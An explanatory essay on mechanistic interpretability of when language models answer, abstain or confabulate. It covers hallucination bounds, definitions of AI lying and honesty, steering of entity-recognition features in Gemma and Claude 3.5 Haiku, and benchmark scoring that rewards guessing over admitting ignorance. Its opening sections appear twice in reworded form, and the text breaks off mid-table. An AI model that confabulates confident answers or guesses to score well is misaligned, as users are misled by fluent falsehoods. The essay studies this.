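# Why language models answer, abstain or confabulate: what their internal mechanisms show, and what that says about honesty

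## Answers, abstentions and confabulations, and how researchers look inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one word or word fragment at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. When a user asks one for a fact, it may give the right answer, say that it lacks the information, or give a false answer that reads like a right one. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's outputs by the computations inside it. Researchers in this field have traced some of the computations that help determine which of these happens.

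In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although Kalai's birthday is in autumn and "I don't know" would have been an acceptable reply. They also asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a title, a university and a year, and all the titles and years were wrong.

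### Errors, confabulations and lies

*Abstention* means declining to answer for lack of knowledge. Chat models also decline for other reasons, such as when a user wants help building a weapon, and the literature often calls both kinds of response "refusal". *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses "knowledge refusal" for replies in which the model cites a lack of information, rather than safety, as the reason for not answering.

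The invented birthdays are *confabulations*: fluent, confident and false answers that a model gives when it lacks a fact or fails to use it, with no sign of intent to deceive. Most papers call them hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues treat them as a special case of *errors*, which are all plausible outputs that aren't valid, including misspelled greetings. A popular superstition repeated as fact is also an error, but it has a different origin from the birthdays because the training text contained the false answer.

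A *lie*, in the usual human sense, is an intentional falsehood that the speaker does not believe. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) find this definition hard to apply to language models, since nobody has settled whether they have beliefs. For AI, they propose instead defining a lie as a false statement that is strategically selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no optimisation towards making it true. The wrong birthdays are hard to see as lies on either definition, and nobody gains from a wrong answer such as 15 June.

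Evans and colleagues also separate two properties that everyday speech runs together. *Truthfulness* concerns statements and the world, while *honesty* concerns statements and what the speaker takes to be true. In their strictest form, with S standing for any statement:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

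Suppose a system mistakes a passing plane for a bird. If it outputs "It's a bird", it is honest but untruthful. If it outputs "It's a plane", perhaps because that answer is rewarded more, the statement is true but the system is dishonest. A count of correct answers therefore measures truthfulness, and drawing conclusions about honesty requires a further claim about what the system takes to be true. An honest system that isn't mistaken about the facts will also be truthful. A system that never states anything is trivially truthful and honest by definition, so Evans and colleagues want developers to aim for informative answers as well.

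They prefer truthfulness as a public standard, partly because an inspector can check it without a theory of machine belief. Where they do discuss belief, they set two conditions on a good way of ascribing it. The beliefs should predict what the system does in situations where it acts competently, and they should correspond naturally to the computations that cause its behaviour. Interpretability research has a bearing on honesty because of that second condition. (An honest *disposition*, a stable tendency across situations, is a stronger property than honesty in one reply.)

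### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. They first split the text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers, typically a few thousand). That vector is the starting value of the *residual stream* at the token's position.

The model then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two parts, and each part reads the residual stream, computes something and adds its result back in:

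new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The attention part consists of *attention heads*. A head at each position assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then copies in a weighted mixture of information from them. Information moves from one token to another only through these heads. The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) works within a single position. It is a set of artificial neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the vector by adding something to it.

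Ferrando and colleagues describe how these parts work together when a model recalls a fact about something such as a song. Early attention heads gather information from the title's tokens at its last token. Later heads extract the relevant attribute from there and move it to the final position of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token.

At that final position the model converts the residual stream into one score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

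probability of token i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of token i. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again. The architecture contains no separate output for ignorance. The opening words of "I don't know" compete for probability with the opening digits of a date, on the same scale, and whatever makes a model abstain has to work by shifting those scores.

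### What training rewards

*Pretraining* adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives high probability to the token that comes next, over an enormous body of text. The objective rewards matching the distribution of text and contains no term for truth. Kalai and colleagues prove that this objective will lead to errors even if the training text contains none.

A model that always output "I don't know" would never err, but it would be a hopeless model of text, and pretraining would push it away from that policy. The proof therefore compares generation with an easier task, which they call Is-It-Valid. A classifier sees a statement, half the time a valid one from the training distribution and half the time a random error, and has to tell which it is. Any language model can do this job if one counts as valid every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Their bound, for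 a model without prompts, is

error rate ≥ 2 × (Is-It-Valid misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that they argue is small after pretraining. For a person's birthday, one date is right and 364 are wrong, so |V|/|E| is tiny. A name doesn't predict a birthday, so a model cannot classify birthdays it never saw as valid or erroneous, and the bound implies that it will generate wrong ones. In one special case, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

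*Post-training* turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on example conversations and then use reinforcement learning, often from human feedback. With human feedback, people compare replies, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the assistant to score well with it. The behaviour this rewards depends on what the developers and raters prefer. Some post-training encourages abstention. Ferrando and colleagues cite Google's technical report on its Gemma 2 models, which credits training examples that encourage refusals with improving factuality. But human raters prefer replies that agree with them, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), and they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). A reward model trained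 on their choices learns to score both kinds of reply highly.

Kalai and colleagues put more weight on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model has probability p of guessing right, it scores p on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing gives a higher average score however small p is. If each wrong answer lost c points, guessing would score higher on average only when p exceeds c/(1+c). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

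I don't think a guess that scoring has encouraged counts as a lie under Evans's definition, even though the process selected it for a benefit.

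## Answers, abstentions and confabulations, and how researchers look inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one word or word fragment at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. When a user asks for a fact, an assistant may give the right answer, reply that it lacks the information, or give a false answer that reads like a right one. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's outputs by the computations inside it. Its researchers have traced some of the computations that distinguish these three outcomes.

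In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model with some 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. On three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn. They also asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a title, a university and a year, and every title and year was wrong.

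### Errors, confabulations and lies

*Abstention* is declining to answer for lack of knowledge. Chat models also decline for other reasons, such as when a user wants help building a weapon, and the literature often calls both kinds "refusal". In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) use "knowledge refusal" for replies that cite a lack of information, rather than safety, as the reason for not answering.

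The invented birthdays are *confabulations*, which are fluent, confident and false answers that a model gives when it lacks a fact or fails to use it, with no sign of intent to deceive. Most papers call them hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as a special case of *errors*, a category that covers every plausible output that isn't valid, including a misspelled greeting. A popular superstition repeated as fact is also an error, but unlike the birthdays, it comes from a false answer in the training text.

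A *lie*, in the usual human sense, is an intentional falsehood that the speaker does not believe. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, find this definition hard to apply to language models because it is unclear whether such systems have beliefs. For AI, they propose defining a lie instead as a false statement that some process has strategically selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards making it true. It is hard to see the wrong birthdays as lies on either definition, partly because nobody gains from an answer such as 15 June.

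Evans and colleagues also separate two properties that everyday speech runs together. *Truthfulness* concerns statements and the world, while *honesty* concerns statements and what the speaker takes to be true. In their strictest form, with S standing for any statement:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

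Suppose a system mistakes a passing plane for a bird. If it outputs "It's a bird", it is honest but untruthful. It could instead output "It's a plane", perhaps because that answer earns a higher reward, and it would then be dishonest even though the statement is true. Counting correct answers therefore measures truthfulness, and the count is evidence about honesty only when combined with a claim about what the system takes to be true. A system that is both honest and not mistaken will be truthful. A system that never states anything is trivially truthful and honest, so developers also have to aim for informative answers.

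Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a public standard, partly because an inspector can check it without a theory of machine belief. Where they do discuss belief, they set two conditions on a good way of ascribing it. The beliefs should predict what the system does in situations where it acts competently, and they should correspond naturally to the computations that cause its behaviour. Interpretability research bears on honesty because of this requirement about computations. (An honest *disposition*, a stable tendency across situations, is a stronger property than honesty in one reply.)

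### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then looks up a vector for each token, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. That vector is the starting value of the *residual stream* at the token's position.

The model then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two parts, and each part reads the residual stream, computes something and adds its result back in:

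new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The attention part consists of *attention heads*. A head at a given position assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then copies in a weighted mixture of their information. Information moves between tokens only through these heads. The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) works within a single position. It consists of artificial neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the vector by adding something to the vector.

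Ferrando and colleagues describe how attention heads work together when a model recalls a fact about something such as a song. Early heads gather information from the title's tokens into its last token. Later heads extract the relevant attribute from there and move it to the final position of the prompt, where it can affect the next word.

At that final position the model converts the residual stream into one score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

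probability of token i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of token i. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. The architecture contains no separate output for ignorance. The opening words of "I don't know" compete for probability with the opening digits of a date, on the same scale, and whatever makes a model abstain has to work by shifting those scores.

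### What training rewards

*Pretraining* adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives high probability to the token that comes next, over a very large body of text. The objective rewards matching the distribution of text and contains no term for truth. Kalai and colleagues show that this objective leads to errors even if the training text contains none.

A model that always output "I don't know" would never err, but it would be a hopeless model of text, and pretraining would push it away from that policy. The proof therefore compares generation with an easier task, which they call Is-It-Valid. A classifier sees a statement, half the time a valid one from the training distribution and half the time a random error, and has to tell which it is. Any language model can do this job if one counts as valid every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Their bound, for a model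 without prompts, is

error rate ≥ 2 × (Is-It-Valid misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that they argue is small after pretraining. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A name doesn't predict a birthday, so a model cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones if it never saw them in training, and the bound implies that it will generate wrong ones. For example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

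*Post-training* turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on example conversations and then use reinforcement learning, often from human feedback. In that case, people compare replies, another network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the assistant to score well with it. The behaviour this rewards depends on what the developers and raters prefer. Some post-training encourages abstention, and Ferrando and colleagues cite Google's technical report on its Gemma 2 models, in which Google attributes improved factuality to training examples that encourage refusals. But human raters also prefer replies that agree with them, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), and they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). A reward model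 that learns from their choices will reproduce both preferences.

Kalai and colleagues emphasize benchmarks more, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model has probability p of guessing right, guessing scores p on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing gives a higher average score however small p is. If each wrong answer lost c points, guessing would raise the average score only when p exceeds c/(1+c). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

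When scoring encourages a model to guess, the guess is probably not a lie under the definition in *Truthful AI*. Training selected it for a benefit, but a guess earns a point only when it is right, so the selection weakly favours truth.

### Reading a model's activations

A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes between input and output. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many neurons. This makes models much harder to interpret than if each neuron stood for one concept. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions in the activations that tend to be active for one recognisable concept, such as Texas.

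If a researcher already has a concept in mind, the simplest tool is a *probe*. The researcher collects activations from prompts with known labels, for instance questions the model answers correctly and questions it gets wrong, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. If it does well on new prompts, the activations contain information about the label in an easily readable form. This shows only a correlation, so the model may not use the information, and the probe may be detecting something that merely goes along with the label, such as how common a name is.

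A *sparse autoencoder* needs no concept in advance. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. In the version that Ferrando and colleagues use, the reconstruction is

SAE(x) = a(x) W_dec + b_dec

where a(x) is a long list of feature activations, nearly all zero, each row of the matrix W_dec is one feature's direction, and b_dec is a constant offset. Training minimises

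‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ ‖a(x)‖₀

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term counts the active features, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most. The name is a human interpretation and, like a probe's accuracy, rests on correlation.

### Changing the activations

To find out whether a feature does anything, researchers interfere with it. *Steering* adds a multiple of the feature's direction d to the residual stream:

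new x = x + α d

If the output then changes as expected from the feature's name, the direction can cause that change. This does not show that the model ordinarily relies on the direction, particularly when the steering is strong. Ferrando and colleagues chose values of α that were about twice the length of the residual stream vector. Steering that strong might disrupt a model whatever its direction, so they repeated it with ten random features for comparison.

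*Ablation* tests whether a behaviour depends on a particular component or direction inside the model. Researchers switch a component off, or replace its output with an average, and see what stops working. They can also edit the model's weights so that no component can write along a chosen direction. If a behaviour disappears, it depended on what they removed. The result is harder to interpret when the behaviour survives, since other components may do the same work.

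*Patching* uses two runs of the same model, such as one with a question about a well-known song and one with the same question about an unknown song. The researcher copies one component's activation from the well-known song's run into the unknown song's run and measures how far the output moves towards the well-known song's answer. Repeating this across layers and positions locates the components that carry the difference between the runs. Patching is less artificial than steering because the model itself produced the copied activation, but the patched run is still a mixture that would not occur naturally.

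### Tracing a whole computation

Steering, ablation and patching work best when a researcher already suspects a particular component. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a multi-laboratory review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, recommends using attribution graphs before researchers have a good hypothesis.

The graphs depend on *transcoders*. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines them, sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, while transcoders imitate what an MLP does to its input. Because an MLP is nonlinear, one feature's effect on its output depends on everything else in the input vector. A transcoder replaces the MLP with sparse features whose contributions simply add together, so researchers can follow one feature's effect on the next.

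*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from Anthropic, which develops Claude, uses a cross-layer version. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Substituting these features for the MLPs gives a *replacement model*. This is only a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of a varied set of prompts, after the team had filtered out the easy cases. To study a given prompt, the team therefore adds back the remaining discrepancies as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and holds the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly, though possibly by a different mechanism.

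An *attribution graph* maps this corrected copy for one prompt and one output token. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is how active the source is and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, so one can read off what drove it and by how much. A full graph can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes while losing about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains, and researchers then group features of similar meaning into "supernodes". Because the attention patterns stay fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but leaves out why the heads looked where they did. It amounts to a causal hypothesis about the original model, and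 the way to test it is to intervene on the original model.

### The Dallas example

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides the standard illustration. It studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A model might instead have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, or memorised a similar sentence.

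The graph contains both routes. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that the researchers label "say a capital" because it promotes the names of capitals as output. The Texas and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin", which raises the logit of the token "Austin". The other route is a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin.

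After fixing the feature groups and their labels, they inhibited each group in the original model. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model output other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. The graph predicts this pattern, which would be surprising if the two branches were an artefact of the replacement model.

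Swapping features is a sharper test than only inhibiting them. The researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the corresponding features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model output "Sacramento". Inhibition alone can show only that a computation needs some part, since many kinds of damage will spoil an answer. Producing the substituted state's correct capital while the prompt still reads "Dallas" takes a more specific mechanism, so the state features evidently feed a step that looks up capitals. The test does not settle how much the shortcut contributed to the original "Austin". The researchers also chose the strength of the intervention themselves, and some swaps to places that were not US states needed a stronger one.

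Other groups have since found the same circuit in other models, helped by Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which released tools for models with public weights. The review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reports both the Texas step and the shortcut in Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller Google model. In *ADAG* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues describe very similar circuitry in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trace it through the model's own MLP neurons, as they did earlier for 50 state-capital questions in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). This is useful corroboration because a circuit found without a transcoder cannot be an artifact of one.

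A single graph is still a record of one prompt, or an "execution trace" in the review's phrase. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, looked for the intermediate step in 100 prompts on Gemma 2 2B, half with a US state as that step and half with a country. Their automated method found features for the right state or country in 97 of the graphs, and a manual check found them in two of the other three. Suppressing these features lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling their activation raised it. The effect held even on prompts that the model had originally answered incorrectly. In those cases, the model represented the right state or country but still gave the wrong answer.

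## How recognising a name switches off "I cannot answer"

The Texas features in the Dallas example help a model use a fact it has. To abstain at the right moments, a model also needs some internal sign of whether it has anything to recall. Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a sign in questions about named things, such as who directed a film. In November 2024 they reported that some features are active on names a model can recall facts about, and others on names it can't. In March 2025 Lindsey and colleagues traced how similar features turn abstention on and off in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models in these studies, all from 2024, are Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B, and the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

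### Sorting names into known and unknown

Ferrando and colleagues took names of four types from Wikidata, a public database of facts: 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs. Wikidata lists attributes for each name, such as a player's birthplace and teams, or a song's artist and album. They gave a model an unfinished sentence containing the type, the name and the attribute they wanted, and let the model complete it.

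They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the names in between. The label depends on the model, so the same song may be "known" for a larger model and "unknown" for a smaller one.

This rule is rough, as the researchers acknowledge. A model can guess a song's genre without having encountered the song, or know a player well and still fail on the particular attributes in the list. The rule also counts a name as "known" if the model can recall something about it, even though the model may lack the fact that a user asks for.

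### Finding features that separate them

The next step was to run the model on these prompts and read the residual stream at the last token of each name, where early attention heads have gathered what the model has on it. Sparse autoencoders, one for each layer, turned those vectors into features. For each feature and each type of name, the researchers computed a separation score:

score = (share of known names on which the feature is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

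A score of 1 means the feature is active on every known name and no unknown one. A score of 0 means it doesn't distinguish known names from unknown ones. Reversing the subtraction identifies features for unknown names.

A feature could score very well on players just by detecting famous basketball players. The researchers wanted something more general, so they took each feature's lowest score across the four types and picked the feature for which this minimum was highest. Here is how that works with two features and invented numbers:

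| Type of name | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 | 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 |
| Films | 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60 | 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Cities | 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65 | 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.01 |
| Songs | 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 | 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02 |
| **Minimum** | **0.55** | **0.01** |

Feature B is much better on players, but the rule picks feature A. The researchers also excluded any feature active on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text, because they wanted features specific to names.

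In Gemma 2 2B, scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The highest-scoring known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the highest-scoring unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". These near-misses are useful examples because they share most of their words with the familiar names, and only the combination is unfamiliar.

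Ferrando and colleagues found negligible correlations between the features' activity and the probability the model gave each token in a large sample of web text, although tokens that activated the unknown-entity feature did tend to be less probable. This suggests that the features don't simply register how surprising a token is, which was a possibility because unfamiliar names are made of unlikely sequences of tokens. It's harder to separate knowledge from familiarity, because names that appear often in training text are usually both familiar and well documented.

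They also tried the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended:

| Share of new songs that activated | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| the unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The differences are in the expected direction, but the detectors are far from perfect. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the new songs activated neither feature. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data, for instance because an older song had the same title, so a few of the apparent mistakes could be correct.

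### Steering a chat model into and out of abstaining

These results show only a correlation between features and labels. To test whether the features affect abstention, Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They steered with the features at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's instruction. They counted a reply as an abstention if it contained one of a set of stock phrases, such as a statement that the model has no access to real-time information.

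Without steering, the model abstained on some questions about each of the four types of name. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised abstention to nearly 100% for all four, while adding the known-entity direction lowered it only slightly.

The researchers also edited the unknown-entity direction out of the model's weights, and abstentions fell sharply. Both this result and the steering suggest that the ordinary model relies on the direction, but I think the edit is better evidence because it doesn't push the activations to an unusual strength.

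In one example, the model replied that it couldn't answer a question about a well-known basketball player after the unknown-entity direction was added. In another, the model abstained when asked about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but made up an answer after the known-entity direction was added.

The effect varies irregularly with the strength of the steering. For example, when asked where Leo Barnhorst, a player on the model's unknown list, was born, the unsteered model answered "Berlin, Germany". With the unknown-entity direction added at a strength of 100, it still answered "Germany". At 200, roughly the length of the residual stream vector, it replied that it had no access to such information. At 500 it began to describe Barnhorst as a professional soccer player, at 600 it abstained again, and from 700 upwards its output was either a request for the correct spelling or garbled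 text. The researchers used strengths of 400 to 550 for their counts. Judging by this one example, abstention can begin at about half that, and stronger steering doesn't reliably produce more of it.

The pattern was similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's chat version already abstained on most of the unknown names, so the researchers tested it on known names as well. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised abstention and removing it from the weights lowered abstention, but adding the known-entity direction did not lower abstention.

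### Effects on the retrieval of facts

The recognition features also affect whether the model fetches facts about a name. In Gemma 2 2B, Ferrando and colleagues identified attention heads that do this. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, a head in layer 18 promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, and a head in layer 20 promotes "NBA" and "basketball". These heads attend more to the name when the model recognises it.

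A head computes a *query* vector at the current position and a *key* vector at each earlier position, then compares them to set its attention. If the recognition features change the key at the name's last token, later heads will give that token more or less weight. The researchers tested this by steering at that token and measuring how much attention later heads gave the name. The unknown-entity direction reduced attention even to well-known names, and the known-entity direction increased attention to unknown ones.

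The researchers compared each result with those of ten random features on 100 prompts. The known-entity feature increased attention significantly more than the random feature in all ten comparisons for both Gemma models, and in seven of ten for Llama. The unknown-entity feature reduced attention significantly in nine of ten comparisons for Gemma 2 2B and all ten for Llama, but in only one of ten for Gemma 2 9B, although the 9B model's second-best unknown-entity feature reduced it significantly in nine. For the Gemma models, the researchers used a strength of 100, about a fifth to a quarter of what they used to change abstention.

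So an unfamiliar name seems to push the chat model towards abstaining and to reduce what the model retrieves from the name. If the model answers anyway, it presumably has to rely more on the rest of the question, which would explain why it gives a plausible sport or birthplace.

Recognition has less effect on the model's answers about its own knowledge. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song, and compared the logits for "Yes" and "No". The model favoured "Yes" even for unknown names. Steering shifted the difference between the logits in the expected directions, but only slightly for unknown names. A feature can therefore control whether a model abstains without making its answers about its own knowledge accurate.

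### Why it matters that the features came from the base model

The sparse autoencoders in this study were trained on the base model, the text predictor before post-training, and the researchers chose the recognition features in that model too. Yet the same directions also affected whether the chat model abstained, which Google had explicitly trained it to do on some questions.

This suggests that the model learned during pretraining to distinguish names it has facts about from names it doesn't, perhaps because treating them differently helps it predict text. Post-training could then connect that distinction to replies such as "I don't have access to that information". Ferrando and colleagues present their result as further evidence that fine-tuning often repurposes existing mechanisms.

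Gemma's statements that it can't answer depend at least partly on a direction that tracks how much it can recall about a name. This makes it less plausible that chat models have only learned to produce such statements after certain kinds of question, regardless of what they can recall. But because the direction tracks recall about the name in general, it can't by itself show whether the model has the particular fact the user wants.

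### The default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to find out how recognising a name affects the reply. They started with Michael Batkin, a name that Haiku doesn't recognise. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the formatting of a conversation, the model continued with "Pickleball". This is a reasonable prediction, since a sport is very likely to come next. When they put the same thing as a user's question and requested a one-word answer, the model instead produced an apology, saying that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

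The graph for the first word of this apology contains two competing routes. In one, features related to sports activate features that promote the names of sports. In the other, which was stronger here, a group of cannot-answer features promotes the apology. The cannot-answer features are typically active in text where an assistant questions the premise of a request or says it has too little information.

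The cannot-answer features have two main sources of input:

- **The conversation format.** Features that are active in nearly any exchange between a user and an assistant feed directly into the cannot-answer features. The researchers conclude that these are on by default, before the model has taken account of what the user is asking.
- **The unfamiliar name.** The tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names activate a group of unknown-name features, which add to the push towards abstaining. These also appear to be on by default whenever a name comes up.

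In the circuit the researchers describe, the push to abstain is already there, and Batkin's name activates nothing that would remove it. The network therefore doesn't have to recognise the name as unknown, which would be an odd requirement because nobody can train a network on every name it will never have seen.

To see what switches off "I cannot answer", they asked the model the same question about Michael Jordan, and it answered "Basketball". The cannot-answer features were all inactive or weaker than on the Batkin prompt. This time they traced the graph back from those features to find what was suppressing them. Features specific to Michael Jordan activated a group of known-entity and known-answer features, which inhibited the cannot-answer features.

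In full, the account of the Jordan prompt runs like this:

1. The conversation format pushes the cannot-answer features up.
2. The tokens "Michael Jordan" activate features specific to him.
3. Those activate the known-entity and known-answer features.
4. The known-entity and known-answer features push the cannot-answer features back down.
5. With little left to promote an apology, the route from the question to "Basketball" determines the reply.

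With Batkin, steps 2 to 4 do not happen.

### Testing the Haiku circuit

If this account is right, artificially activating the known-entity and known-answer features on the Batkin prompt should suppress the apology. It did, and the model named a sport. Lindsey and colleagues describe the sport as seemingly random and give chess as one example. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers published the same day, reports that the model answered "chess" quite consistently. The difference doesn't matter much for the mechanism, because the answer isn't based on knowledge of Batkin in either version.

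They then tried the reverse on the Jordan prompt. When they inhibited the known-answer features, the model sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". These replies are odd, but the prompt asked for one word, which makes a normal apology difficult. The replies at least suggest that the model had become less able to give an answer it plainly had.

The two tests show that these features can push the model towards either answering or declining. The Batkin test is more informative, because many kinds of damage might stop a model from answering "Basketball", but replacing an apology with a fluent, on-topic answer takes a more specific change.

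### A familiar name without the fact

The mechanism that helps the model here can also misfire, and Lindsey and colleagues found a case where it did so without any intervention. They asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write.

For comparison, they asked Haiku to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote their study. Haiku apologised and replied that it could not confidently name one.

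The model abstains on the Batson prompt much as it does on the Batkin one. Features for the assistant's role and two features for unknown names activate the cannot-answer features, and none of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt are active. When the researchers switched the known-answer features on, the cannot-answer and unknown-name features weakened and the model made something up. The effect grew as they turned the features up, as one would expect if the inhibition is a matter of degree.

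On the Karpathy prompt, several of the known-entity and known-answer features were already active. They were weaker than for Jordan, but they still inhibited the cannot-answer and unknown-name features. When the researchers substantially inhibited these known-entity and known-answer features, the cannot-answer features became more active and the model eventually abstained. This test matters most here because it turned a naturally occurring confabulation into an abstention by suppressing the features that the researchers thought had caused it.

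Haiku therefore answered because it recognised Karpathy's name, which suppressed the push to abstain even though the model could not supply a paper he had written. It then made a good guess based on his field, deep learning. Anthropic describes such misfires as cases where the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. That isn't quite right here, since the guess was plausible only because the model had information about Karpathy's field.

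Nothing the researchers describe suggests that the model had a correct title and withheld it. If a correct title were stored somewhere and the model had failed to retrieve it, the account would be much the same, and the answer would still fit the definition of confabulation. A user would find the error hard to spot because the model's general knowledge of Karpathy makes the wrong title believable.

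### A toy version with numbers

The logic is easier to see as a sum. The numbers below are invented for illustration and don't come from any model. Suppose the total input to the cannot-answer features is

C = 3 + U − K

where 3 is the constant push from the conversation format, U is the push from unknown-name features and K is the inhibition from known-entity and known-answer features. Suppose also that the model abstains when C is greater than 2.

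| Question | U | K | C | Can the model supply the fact? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | 0 | 4 | −1 | Yes | Right answer |
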